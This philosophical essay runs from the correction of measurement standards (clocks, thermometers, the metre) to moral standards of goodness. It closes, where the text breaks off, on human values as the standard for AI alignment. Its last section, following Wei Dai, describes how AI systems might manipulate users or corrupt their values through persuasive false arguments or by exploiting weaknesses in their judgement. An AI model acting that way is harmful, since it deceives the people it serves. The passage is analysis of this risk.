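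Observations of several bodies can show that the Earth's rotation is keeping bad time. If the Earth has lost 20 seconds, the Moon, Sun and planets will all be 20 seconds further along than calculated. In that time the Moon moves about 11 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), Mercury moves 3.4 arcseconds along its orbit, and the Sun appears to move 0.8. A bad clock should produce errors in proportion to these speeds. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones, Britain's Astronomer Royal, showed that the errors for the Sun and the inner planets were in this proportion to the Moon's, once he had allowed for the effect of the tides on the Moon's orbit.

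Mercury's orbit also revealed an error in the theory, because it rotates by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. No change to the clock could remove this discrepancy without making the predicted positions of the other bodies wrong, so it counted against the law. Einstein's theory of gravity explained it in 1915.

Clocks on the ground supplied separate evidence. In the 1930s the best pendulum clocks and the first quartz clocks showed the Earth running slightly fast in some months and slow in others, by less than a thousandth of a second a day. Astronomers had set the clocks' average rate by the stars, and so by the Earth's rotation, but this can't explain why different kinds of clock showed the Earth running slow in the same months.

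The French astronomer André Danjon worried that this reasoning was circular. The planets' motions show that the Earth's rotation is uneven only if the law of gravitation is right, but that law describes how positions change with time, and astronomers had tested it with time taken from the Earth. The circularity does little harm because the length of the day varies by only a few parts in a hundred million. The Earth was easily a steady enough clock to establish the law, and the law was then accurate enough to reveal the clock's errors. Anyone defending the Earth as a steady clock would have to find an error in the law that has the same effect as a slow clock for every body at once, and then explain why quartz crystals show that effect too.

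The long-term slowing of the Earth's rotation comes mainly from tidal friction. Dickinson (2026), in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, estimates that the day lengthens by 2.3 milliseconds per century. At that rate, a clock set to the current length of the day would be about 42 seconds ahead of the Earth after a hundred years.

The next definition, in force from 1956 to 1967, made the second 1/31,556,925.9747 of the tropical year 1900, according to *Report from the CCTF* (Dimarcq and Tavella, 2025), a presentation from the international committee that advises on time standards. The tropical year is the year of the seasons. Because this definition relied on a particular past year, which nobody could time again, astronomers had to work out the length of the second from theory and the present positions of the Moon and planets. In 1967 the CGPM redefined the second as 9,192,631,770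 periods of a particular radiation from caesium-133, a number chosen to match the astronomical second.

### Thermometers without a temperature scale

Makers of early thermometers marked 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divided the distance between them evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed everywhere between those two points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. These figures come from *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture slides on the 2004 book of the same name by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang.

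At most one of these fluids expands evenly as it gets hotter, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out which. People need a rule to get the temperature from the height of a column, but they can't test that rule without already knowing some temperatures. Tal (2013) recounts in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that the physicist Ernst Mach concluded there is no fact of the matter until people choose a standard fluid.

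In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating how hot the mixture ought to be. For a mixture he calculated to be at 40 degrees, on a scale that put boiling water at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so mercury came by far the closest. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and the chemist John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, thought this was false. Nobody could settle that disagreement without relying on thermometers, whose accuracy was the original question.

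Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, asked for less. A type of thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least give the same reading in the same conditions, whichever instrument of that type someone uses. Regnault called this *comparability*. He made mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer, which uses the pressure of trapped air:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
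| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers are 6.5 degrees apart in the last row, so they can't both be right, whatever temperature is and whatever the air thermometer reads. They disagree because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different glasses expand differently. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. Up to about 340 °C, they never disagreed by more than 0.3 degrees.

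The test assumes only that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*. This is much safer than De Luc's assumption. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held very little air and that mercury thermometers agree well enough at the moderate temperatures there.

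Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer but can't show that one is right. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers share the fault and still agree with one another. Regnault also tried a thermometer filled with a different gas, which differed from the air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees at 320 °C. If that type had proved just as comparable as air, his test could not have decided between them.

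### Enriching and correcting

Chang calls the process in such cases *epistemic iteration*. People can start without a secure foundation, from knowledge they suspect is imperfect. They use it to build the next stage and judge that stage by whether it serves their aims better, for example by being more consistent or more precise.

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* includes a simple case from the thermometer maker Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The mixing vessel distorts the result unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which is what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the process.

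A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose one part of water at 100° goes into a vessel with two parts at 0°, and the vessel takes as much heat to warm as one part of water. Without the vessel, the mixture would be at 33.33°. If the vessel starts at 50°, the reading is (100 + 0 + 0 + 50) ÷ 4 = 37.5°. If it starts the next round at 37.5°, the reading is 34.38°, and repeating the step gives 33.59° and then 33.40°. Each round removes three-quarters of the remaining error. The experimenter can stop when the vessel's starting temperature matches the mixture's final temperature, which he can check without knowing the right answer in advance. He can't remove an error in the thermometer this way, because he uses the same thermometer in every round.

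Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. In *enrichment*, people keep the earlier system and refine it. Bodily sensation gives a rough order from cold to hot, a thermoscope (a thermometer without numbers) makes the order finer and more regular, and a thermometer adds numbers. In *self-correction*, an inquiry that starts from the earlier system ends by revising that system's claims. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on a pair of glasses by looking through those same glasses. People first trusted thermoscopes because they roughly agreed with sensation. But caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, while thermoscopes show the opposite, as Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, and people believed the thermoscope over sensation.

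The definition of the second has undergone both self-correction and enrichment. Astronomers corrected themselves when they concluded that days vary in length, because they gave up the belief on which they had built their clocks. The change to caesium in 1967 was closer to enrichment, since metrologists matched the new second to the old one and gained precision.

### An atom that no clock contains

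The caesium definition refers to an atom at rest, at absolute zero, and undisturbed. The philosopher Eran Tal has made this odd feature the centre of his work on clocks. Atoms in real clocks are warm, moving, and exposed to magnetic fields, all of which shift the frequency of the radiation. Clock operators have to calculate each shift from a theoretical model and correct for it.

According to NIST's *Think You Know What a Second Is?*, raising a clock by one centimetre changes its rate by one part in 10¹⁸, because time runs faster where gravity is weaker. A clock a kilometre up therefore needs a correction of one part in 10¹³, about a thousand times the uncertainty of the best caesium clocks. The models are good but not perfect, so even those clocks realise the second only to about one part in 10¹⁶. On Tal's view, it therefore makes sense to ask how accurate the standard second is, and it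 is never perfectly accurate.

The metre bar was its own realisation, so no one could have asked in the same sense whether it realised the metre accurately. Every caesium clock is only a realisation of the second, and none is correct by definition. Wittgenstein's remark about measuring a standard by itself would apply only to the ideal caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce.

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time worldwide, doesn't come from any one clock either. About 450 clocks in 85 laboratories contribute to it, according to Dimarcq and Tavella. The bureau at Sèvres collects the readings and calculates a weighted average afterwards. Isaac, summarising Tal, explains that a clock gets more weight the better it has agreed with UTC in the past. The best caesium clocks are too complicated to run continuously, so laboratories use them to calibrate the rest.

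Tal infers from this that the stability of UTC doesn't divide neatly into a natural part and a human part. The procedure gives more weight to clocks that agree with an average, and those same clocks then largely determine the next average. If nine clocks out of ten drifted together, the average would drift with them, and the tenth, though steady, would look erratic and lose its weight. Calibration against caesium is the main protection against this.

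### Three clocks

A laboratory with three clocks, and nothing better to check them against, can estimate how unsteady each one is by a method metrologists call the *three-cornered hat*. This is better than ranking the clocks by how well they follow the average.

Each day the staff record how many nanoseconds each clock gains or loses on the other two. They can't observe any clock's own error, only the differences. Let A, B and C stand for the variances of the three clocks' daily errors. (Variance is a measure of scatter: the average squared distance from the mean.) Let AB be the variance of the difference between clocks A and B, and so on. If the errors are independent, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances:

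AB = A + B

AC = A + C

BC = B + C

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves 2A, so

A = ½ (AB + AC − BC)

and similarly for the other clocks. Suppose the differences have variances of 5, 10 and 13. Then A is ½ (5 + 10 − 13) = 1, B is ½ (5 + 13 − 10) = 4, and C is ½ (10 + 13 − 5) = 9. The typical daily errors are the square roots of these, 1, 2 and 3 nanoseconds. The laboratory now has a figure for its best clock, although it had only worse clocks to compare it with. Two clocks would not have been enough, because they give only the sum A + B.

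Independence does much of the work. Suppose the clocks stand in one room, and changes in its temperature add the same error to all of them. The error cancels out of every difference, as a shared drift does when metrologists weigh kilograms against one another, so the staff see the same 5, 10 and 13 as before, however large it is. If only A and B share a room, the result is worse in a way, because it is unfair to C:

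| | True variances (A, B, C) | Differences (AB, AC, BC) | Calculated variances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared error | 1, 4, 9 | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 |
| All three share an error of variance 100 | 101, 104, 109 | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 |
| A and B share an error of variance 4 | 5, 8, 9 | 5, 14, 17 | 1, 4, 13 |

In the second row, the best clock is ten times less steady than it appears. In the third, A and B look steadier than they are, and their shared error is attributed to C. The staff can sometimes detect a problem from the arithmetic. Differences of 2, 3 and 9, for example, would give A an impossible variance of −2, so the staff would know that the errors were not independent or that they had too few days of data. Neither of the shared errors in the table produces a negative variance.

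The method also says nothing about a constant error. A clock that gains exactly one second every day has a variance of zero.

### The next second

Metrologists now want to replace the caesium definition of the second with one based on *optical clocks*, which use visible or near-visible light instead of microwaves. More than fifty exist or are under development. Dimarcq and Tavella put the uncertainty of the best ones below one part in 10¹⁸, or about 3 nanoseconds in a hundred years.

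Metrologists can tell that optical clocks are steadier than caesium clocks even while caesium defines the second. They can't state an optical clock's frequency in cycles per second more exactly than caesium allows, but they can compare two optical clocks directly. The frequency of an ytterbium clock divided by that of a strontium clock is about 1.2075, a pure number that doesn't depend on the length of a second. If separate laboratories agree on this ratio to eighteen digits, their clocks must be steadier relative to one another than caesium clocks are. This is Regnault's test again, with an extra comparison between different types of clock.

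The plan calls for independent optical clocks to agree to within five parts in 10¹⁸. In October 2025, Dimarcq and Tavella reported that clocks of the same type from different laboratories had not yet agreed that closely, and that some comparisons showed "noticeable inconsistencies". At least some clocks must therefore have errors that their operators haven't found.

Paris Observatory's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) reports that a strontium clock has since calibrated international atomic time for a full year, to about two parts in 10¹⁶. Senaviratne's *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* (2026) describes a clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory that has met another requirement, a validated uncertainty of about two parts in 10¹⁸.

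CGPM's *Resolution 5* (2022) had asked for a preferred atom or set of atoms by 2026. Metrologists couldn't agree on one, but the target for a new definition is still 2030. One option is to fix the frequency of a single kind of atom, as now. Another is to fix a weighted average of several frequencies, possibly with weights that change later under rules agreed in advance. A changing average could take in better clocks without a new vote, though it would make the second harder to explain. Under either option, the new second has to match the caesium second to within three parts in 10¹⁶, so in Chang's terms the change would be an enrichment.

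### Whether agreement reaches the world

Clocks and thermometers improved because people made instruments agree. Philosophers disagree about whether this tells anyone about time and temperature, or only about instruments.

*Coherentists* hold that a measurement is justified by how well it fits with the rest of what people know and do, not by a foundation that needs no support. Chang, a coherentist, argues that even if science ultimately aims at truth, nobody can use truth to judge its progress, since that would require knowing the true temperature without using a thermometer. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, similarly notes that when people first built thermometers, they had no existing thermometer to settle which fluid was right. He thinks the questions "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" can only be answered together. This circularity seems vicious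 only to people who insist on starting without any assumptions.

Isaac accepts this history but not the conclusion. He thinks successful measurement reveals *fixed points*, stable features of the world that don't depend on human interests or on any particular theory. His main evidence is that methods with different assumptions converge. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance, from the jiggling of tiny grains in water, from the charge of the electron, from the glow of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. The jiggling that provided the evidence in the first method interfered with the second, Robert Millikan's experiment with drops of oil, yet the values came out close together. Their agreement can't prove that matter consists of particles, because all the methods assumed it, but none of them assumed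 a value for the constant.

He also appeals to precision. People can save a classification by redrawing its boundaries, as astronomers did when they decided that Pluto wasn't a planet, but they can't change the difference between 253.00 and 250.05. Repeated measurements converge only if the quantity they measure stays the same. This answers part of Tal's argument about UTC, because the bureau can choose to give more weight to clocks that agree but can't make them agree.

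Convergence between different methods seems much better evidence than precision. Millikan's 1913 value for the electron's charge was precise but about 0.6% too low, because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same figure would have given the same wrong answer more precisely. Physicists found the mistake after they measured the charge with X-rays and crystals, a method that didn't depend on the viscosity of air.

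Even when measurements converge, a stubborn defender of the solar day could say that the Earth turns evenly and that atoms, quartz crystals, the Moon and the planets all speed up and slow down together. As with the bent metre bar, the readings alone couldn't refute him. Isaac can accept this, since his fixed points consist only of a pattern of distances between values. He seems right that this pattern is in the world, and a coherentist who denied it would have trouble explaining why it was so hard to get instruments to agree.

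The coherentists are right that the pattern doesn't determine which thing to call steady. People have to decide that, and not on physical grounds alone. In the abstracts for *Special Session: Redefinition of the Second* (2026), the physicist Gaëtano Mileti finds that the choice of caesium in 1967 also depended on negotiations between institutions. But the choice between the Earth and the atoms wasn't arbitrary, because the tides explain why the Earth would slow down.

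### What a correction needs

People can correct a standard from within a practice if they have several *comparators*. When two instruments disagree, something is wrong, but it takes a third to suggest where the fault lies. The comparators needn't be better than the standard overall. No pendulum clock was as steady as the Earth's rotation over a century, but the clocks only had to be steadier over a few months.

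The comparators' errors also have to be independent, at least in part. Nobody can establish this from the readings, as the three clocks show, so people have to judge it from how the instruments work. Ten clocks from one factory might all be wrong in the same way, but a quartz crystal and the orbit of Mercury have almost nothing in common that could cause this. The need for independent errors is also why metrologists wanted both Kibble balances and silicon spheres before they redefined the kilogram.

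Someone who has found a disagreement still needs *trusted regularities* to decide what to blame. Astronomers trusted the law of gravitation, and Regnault trusted the principle that a thing has only one temperature at a time. The regularity has to be more secure than the standard in the respect that matters, but it doesn't have to be beyond doubt or even exactly true. Newton's law isn't exactly true, yet astronomers used it to show that the Earth's rotation is uneven. People also have to be ready to blame the regularity instead if the errors don't fit the pattern a faulty standard would produce, as with Mercury's orbit.

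Finally, a correction needs a *purpose*, because a disagreement is worth correcting only if it causes a problem. UTC has used atomic seconds since 1972, but timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep it within a second of the Earth's rotation. Navigators who worked from the stars needed that, since one second of rotation is nearly half a kilometre at the equator. The Earth keeps time no better now than in 1972, but few people still navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone needs civil time to follow the rotation so closely. The extra seconds also disrupt computer networks, and Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026) adds that timekeepers faced having to remove a second for the first time. In October 2026 the CGPM decided to let the difference grow to as much as an hour, starting on 20 May 2027.

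People mostly agree that clocks should be steady. Tal doubts that the same process would work for questionnaires about well-being, where researchers also have to ask whether they are measuring the right thing. He cites the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who argues that the answer depends on ethical considerations as much as on stability. A questionnaire could give the same scores year after year, and match every other questionnaire, while leaving out something that matters to a person's well-being.

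## Persons and attitudes as standards of goodness

Anyone who faults a well-being questionnaire for leaving something out relies on an idea of what is good for people. Several moral philosophers have explained goodness as metrologists once explained the metre, by naming a defining standard. For some the standard is a person, either God or an admirable human being, and for others it is people's own attitudes.

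### God and the metre bar

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The modern version of the question is a problem for *divine command theory*, the view that acts are right because God commands them. If God commands them because they are already right, their rightness doesn't depend on God. If they are right only because God commands them, a command from God would make it right to torture a child.

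Many defenders of the theory reply that God would never command this, because God is loving and just. On their view, God's commands create obligations, and God's goodness explains the commands. They then have to say what makes God good. The philosopher William Alston, who offered suggestions to divine command theorists but was not one himself, answered that God is the standard of goodness. An act of love is good because it resembles God, just as a table is a metre long because it matches the bar in Paris.

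Alston distinguishes two kinds of predicate. A *Platonic* predicate, such as "triangle", applies to whatever fits a general description, and no particular triangle has a special role. A *particularist* predicate applies to things because of how they compare with one individual. Alston treats "a metre long" as particularist and proposes that "good" is too.

The real bar doesn't quite suit him. As Koons (2012) points out in *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?*, its makers were trying to match an earlier definition. That was why Herschel could call the bar too short, and Alston doesn't want anyone to be able to say the same of God. So Koons imagines a bar that set the length of the metre for the first time, much like the stick of Salmon's caveman. He then compares two explanations:

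- This length is one metre because the bar has it.
- The bar is one metre long because it has this length.

If the metre bar is the standard, a certain length is a metre because the bar has that length, and it is backwards to say that the bar is a metre long because it has that length. By the same reasoning, Alston has to hold that love is good because God is loving, and can't also hold that God is good because God is loving. Yet he writes that God is good "by virtue of being loving, just, merciful and so on". Koons argues that Alston can't hold both, because if God's goodness comes first, it can't consist in anything, and calling God good tells us no more than calling God by the nonsense word "fnord".

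Alston's defence is that explanations have to stop somewhere. Someone who thinks love is good because of a general principle can't explain the principle either. Koons replies that explaining why something is so differs from explaining what it is. Even if nobody could explain why electrons have a negative charge, physicists could still describe what a negative charge does, but Koons argues that Alston can't say even what God's goodness is.

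The sentence "the bar is one metre long" is nearly as empty, but this is harmless because nobody admires the bar for being a metre long. People who call God good, however, mean it as praise and think they have reasons for it.

### Why not love and justice?

Morriston (2001), in *Must There Be a Standard of Moral Goodness Apart from God?*, asks why God should be the standard. Metrologists could have chosen a different stick as the metre bar, and they could replace the one they chose. Alston admits that his comparison of God to the metre bar fails here, since he doesn't think it is arbitrary that God is the standard. The obvious reason it isn't arbitrary is that only God is perfectly loving and just. But in that case, Morriston says, we might as well make love and justice the standard. If explanations have to stop somewhere, they can stop at those traits without going on to the individual who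 has them.

This objection seems right. The hardness and stability of the 1889 metre bar were good reasons for using it, but they had nothing to do with how long a metre should be, so the bar could be an excellent standard even though the length of the unit was arbitrary. The reasons for choosing God as the standard of goodness are love and justice, which are the traits that the standard was supposed to make good, so anyone who gives those reasons has already judged the traits to be good.

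Morriston also uses Kripke's account of the metre against Alston. If the bar only fixes the reference of "metre", then other sticks are a metre long because they have a certain length, and they would still have that length if the bar vanished. If God fixes the reference of "good" in the same way, people are good because they are loving and just, and they could be loving and just even if there were no God.

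Alston needs the opposite result, that nobody could be good or bad if God didn't exist. The philosopher Robert Adams, who holds a similar view, speculates that nothing would be excellent in a world without God. Morriston finds this hard to believe. A theist might answer that God exists necessarily, and that in standard logic any claim about what would follow from an impossibility is trivially true. Morriston replies that some of these claims are plainly false, such as "If God had not existed, God would have created the world."

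He allows one way to avoid choosing between God and the traits. Some theologians hold that God is identical with God's own nature, so that divine love and justice are not separate from God.

### Pointing at good people

In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) uses human beings as her standard. She starts from an idea of Kripke's and Hilary Putnam's about natural substances. Long before anyone knew about atoms, people could point at a sample and use "gold" for whatever is the same stuff as that. Zagzebski proposes that, similarly, good persons are "persons like that", where we point at *exemplars* such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. We pick them out by admiring them, without needing to know what makes them good.

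Zagzebski defines other moral terms in the same way. A virtue is a trait we admire in an exemplar, and a good life is one that exemplars desire. A duty is an act that an exemplar would feel guilty for not doing. Researchers have to find out what exemplars have in common, and she cites a psychological study that suggests there are three types: the just, the brave and the caring.

Zagzebski's approach avoids part of Koons's objection. Chemists eventually found out what gold is, and research on exemplars might likewise reveal what their goodness consists in. A particular exemplar would then matter no more to what goodness is than the first nugget of gold matters to what gold is. That would be a problem for Alston, who wants goodness to depend on God, but Zagzebski has no reason to insist that it depends on a particular exemplar such as Confucius.

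She accepts that an exemplar can turn out not to be good, just as a sample we took for water can turn out to be something else. She thinks we can't be wrong about most of our samples of water, because "water" means stuff like those samples. But she allows that a whole community might choose its exemplars so badly that "even its concept of the good is mistaken".

In Law's system of measuring sticks, the majority of sticks could never be too short. Zagzebski can say that a majority of people is wrong about goodness only if there is something they can be wrong about when they admire someone. She compares admiration to eyesight and memory, which we generally trust without a guarantee that they are accurate. But the things we see exist whether or not we see them. If admiration works like that, exemplars are closer to realisations of goodness than to a standard that defines it, and even the best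 of them could fall short of it.

Linda Zagzebski's main example of a moral saint in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017) was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. *The use of biographical narratives in exemplarist moral education* (Brooks, Coates and Gulliford, 2021) quotes her as more certain that Vanier was admirable than of the definition of "compassion". In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche upheld six women's accusations of abuse against him. A second report validated the testimonies of 25 women, according to L'Arche Canada's *L'Arche releases independent report into the abusive practices of founder Jean Vanier* (2023).

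When people learned that Vanier had exploited women who came to him for spiritual guidance, they concluded that he was no saint, rather than that a saint may do such things. Brooks and colleagues think the case undermines Zagzebski's confidence in exemplars, and suggest that her theory also needs an account of what a good person is.

A defender could answer that a prospector who finds that one nugget is fool's gold throws it away and goes on defining gold by the rest. The reply is fair logically, since comparison with the others can expose a single bad exemplar. But people didn't need to check how Francis of Assisi had behaved, because they were already surer that sexual exploitation is wrong than that any particular person is good. This supports the argument in the article *The circularity of moral exemplarity* that people can't pick out exemplars without relying on descriptions they already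 accept.

The article *Moral Exemplarity* raises a further difficulty, arguing that Zagzebski's theory of meaning can't account for radical disagreement about whom to admire. Suppose that one town admires a general and another admires the soldier who refused his orders. If each town uses "good" to mean "like that" while pointing at the person it admires, each may be right in its own sense of the word, even though the townspeople think they disagree.

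### What we would value

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a standard based on attitudes. On his theory, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

Lewis uses "valuing" to mean wanting to want something. An addict who wants his drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines as fully as possible what the thing in question would be like. "We" means the speaker and people like the speaker. The theory allows for mistakes, because people often value things they have imagined badly. Their present attitudes are only evidence of what they would value under better conditions.

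But if we had been disposed to value cruelty even after imagining it fully, cruelty would have been a value by this definition. One repair is to tie "value" to the dispositions we actually have, much as Kripke ties "metre" to the length that his stick actually had. We can then say that cruelty would still not have been a value, even if we had been disposed to value it.

Lewis considered this repair and thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it. If people with cruel dispositions had defined "value" by those dispositions, they would have used the word as correctly as we do. Similarly, if someone had heated the stick in Kripke's example, the people defining "metre" would have correctly used the word for a slightly greater length, but nobody minds that. It matters much more if the only reason to rank kindness above cruelty is that our dispositions happen to favour it.

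Lewis thought that people may expect values to be the same whatever anyone's dispositions are. If so, he conceded, there are strictly speaking no values, and what we are disposed to value only comes close enough to deserve the name.

### A fixed meaning for "right"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gave a related account in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He wanted to know what a machine would have to compute to do what is right. He argues that "right" stands for an enormous set of questions that people ask about a situation but cannot list in full, such as whether a child lived, whether anyone else was killed, and whether people are happy and in control of their own lives.

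Yudkowsky explains the idea with two ways of understanding "sexy". It can be a function of both an observer and the person observed, so that the answer changes with the observer. Or it can stand for one particular observer's taste, so that the only input is the person observed. He takes "right" in the second way. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because none of the questions that determine what is right is about what he wants. He might kill someone, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

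The questions also include the arguments that would change Yudkowsky's mind if he heard them. His present values therefore only approximate what he would conclude if he knew all the facts and had, say, a million years to think. This means people can make moral mistakes, and his usual example is ancestors who thought they should enslave defeated enemies. On this view, no argument would persuade every possible mind. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would be unmoved, though Yudkowsky expects human beings to have enough in common to argue usefully.

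The philosopher Richard Chappell reads this as a theory in which "right" is a rigid designator. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things like happiness and freedom. The speaker's own values, suitably idealised, determine that the word refers to those things, but they aren't part of its meaning, so a change in the speaker's desires wouldn't make murder right. A version of Chappell with a murderer's values, however, would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" would be true.

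Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept the label because he took it to imply that a sound such as "fair" has a built-in meaning, so that anyone who uses it for something else is mistaken. Kripke's term doesn't imply this, since it leaves other speakers free to use the same sound differently. When Chappell explained his reading more fully, Yudkowsky said it sounded good to him, but he still wanted to avoid talk of "reference". He thought asking how moral concepts came to pick out certain properties was like asking how counting came to pick out the numbers. He preferred to ask how those concepts gained the power to move us. The disagreement seems to be mostly about vocabulary, since both men hold that the pill wouldn't make killing right.

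Chappell's deeper objection is that the theory denies some real disagreements. Suppose that Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information or argument would move either of them. The theory implies that they mean different things by "wrong" and so don't really disagree, but Chappell thinks they obviously do. He also objects that, on this theory, people could know without any investigation that their own fundamental values are right, just as Kripke's definer knows that the stick is a metre long. A defender can correctly reply that people are often mistaken about what their fundamental values are, but the values themselves would still be beyond error, which is what Chappell finds implausible.

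### A pill for cruelty

Suppose that a pill makes everyone approve of cruelty. To keep the example simple, let "good" mean whatever people approve of, with no idealising. What the pill does to cruelty then depends on how the definition treats time and merely possible situations:

| "Good" means what people approve of... | If people had taken the pill, but didn't | After people really take the pill |
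| --- | --- | --- |
| in the situation and at the time under discussion | Cruelty would be good | Cruelty is good |
| in the actual world, at the time under discussion | Cruelty would be bad | Cruelty is good |
| in the actual world, on the day before the pill | Cruelty would be bad | Cruelty is bad |

The middle row shows the limits of the repair that Lewis considered, which ties "value" to our actual dispositions. This works for a pill that would change our dispositions but that nobody takes. If someone puts the pill in the water supply next year, however, the changed dispositions will be our actual ones, and the definition can exclude them only by specifying a date.

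Under an undated definition, the manufacturer could market the pill as a solution to cruelty. Preventing cruelty is slow and expensive, while the pill would quickly make all of it good. Nobody who hates cruelty would accept this solution, because they want less cruelty, not more approval of it. Chappell counts it in favour of Yudkowsky's theory that it does not support such a scheme.

People who have taken the pill could still discover that their attitudes had changed. Old diaries and laws would show them that people used to condemn cruelty. But this comparison wouldn't show which set of attitudes was at fault, and by their new standard the pill-takers would conclude that their ancestors had been too squeamish.

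### The standard of 1800

A dated definition keeps cruelty bad, but one adopted earlier would have preserved the attitudes of its time. People in 1800 might have tried to protect morality from corruption by permanently defining "good" as what they approved of that year. Slavery was then legal in most of the Americas, and the United States census counted nearly 900,000 enslaved people. If the standard was the approval of those who held power, slavery would still be acceptable today. The abolitionists who later changed public opinion would have led people away from the standard, just as the pill does. Under a dated definition, every later change in attitudes is a departure from the standard, so the date alone can't be used to tell corruption from improvement.

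People who call slavery a mistake think that its supporters were wrong at the time, not just that attitudes have changed since 1800. They must therefore be judging the supporters' attitudes by some other standard, as Herschel judged the first metre bar by the Earth.

The definition may be based on the wrong people's attitudes. The enslaved hadn't approved of slavery, and those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had already risen up and overthrown it. If their attitudes count, defining goodness as "what people approved of in 1800" no longer clearly makes slavery good. This is a good objection, but it relies on a judgement that everyone's attitudes should count. Many slaveholders would have rejected that judgement, and the attitudes of 1800 don't determine whose attitudes set the standard.

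Lewis and Yudkowsky offer a different answer, since neither makes unreflective approval the standard. A Lewisian definition dated 1800 would set the standard by what people then would have valued if they had fully imagined the lives of the enslaved, and Yudkowsky's by what they would have concluded after hearing all the arguments. Slavery could then have been an error even by the standards of 1800. This is plausible for many of its supporters, who had false beliefs about the people they enslaved and deliberately avoided imagining their lives. It is less plausible that all slaveholders would have changed their minds under ideal conditions. If some would still have approved of slavery, Lewis could exclude them from "we", and on Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky they would mean something else by "right", but neither response shows that they were mistaken.

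Idealising also requires a way to distinguish learning from tampering. A pill that changes people's minds without giving them reasons is easy to exclude. Other influences, such as speeches, are harder to classify because they can persuade people by informing them, flattering them or wearing them down. According to Yudkowsky, what counts as an argument is part of what "right" stands for. If so, a definition dated 1800 would preserve that year's ideas about good arguments as well as its opinions. A slaveholder who trusted proofs from scripture and dismissed the testimony of slaves might never find his mistake, even if he reasoned by his own rules for a million years.

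## Human values as the yardstick of AI alignment

AI companies already use people's attitudes as a working standard. They train language models on human writing, ask people which of two answers they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If a system counts as aligned when it agrees with human values, those values are the defining standard, and the ratings are one realisation of that standard.

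Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that a system could be aligned with its users in this sense and still corrupt their values.

### How an aligned system could corrupt values

A program that recognises objects in ordinary photographs can fail badly on pictures unlike those it learned from, or on pictures altered to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People formed them in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random.

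An AI system could take people out of that range while doing exactly what they ask. It might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas can adapt, or entertainments they can't resist. If someone wants help with a moral question, it might give them a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. And a system that searches for whatever people like best may end up choosing options that exploit weaknesses in their judgement.

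Other systems might manipulate people on behalf of owners who stand to gain. Dai expects manipulating people to be easier than protecting them from manipulation. An attacker can check whether the target's opinions have changed, so a system can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. People could refuse to listen to anyone, but then they would also stop learning.

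### Whether values can be misaligned with themselves

One reader asked Dai how a value system could be misaligned with itself, when for the purposes of alignment it is the truth that everything else has to match. Spelled out, the objection is:

1. A system is aligned if it acts in agreement with human values.
2. So anything misaligned disagrees with human values.
3. Human values can't disagree with human values.
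4. So human values can't be misaligned.
5. If an AI system changes what people value, the new values are now the human values, and a system that serves them is aligned.

The reader added that if there is an objective morality, people should align AI with that instead of with anyone's values.

The first four steps hold, but they show no more than dividing the metre bar's length by itself. Step 5 is the one that would defeat Dai, and it doesn't follow from the others. It assumes an undated definition, on which "human values" means whatever people value when someone consults them. The three charges against a metre bar also apply to values, and each needs something different:

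| Charge | What it says about human values | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | They have changed, and serving the new ones isn't alignment | A dated definition |
| Error at adoption | They never matched what they were meant to match | Something that values are supposed to realise |
| Unfitness for purpose | They fail to give people the guidance they need | A purpose, but no date or target |

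### Drift and the choice of a date

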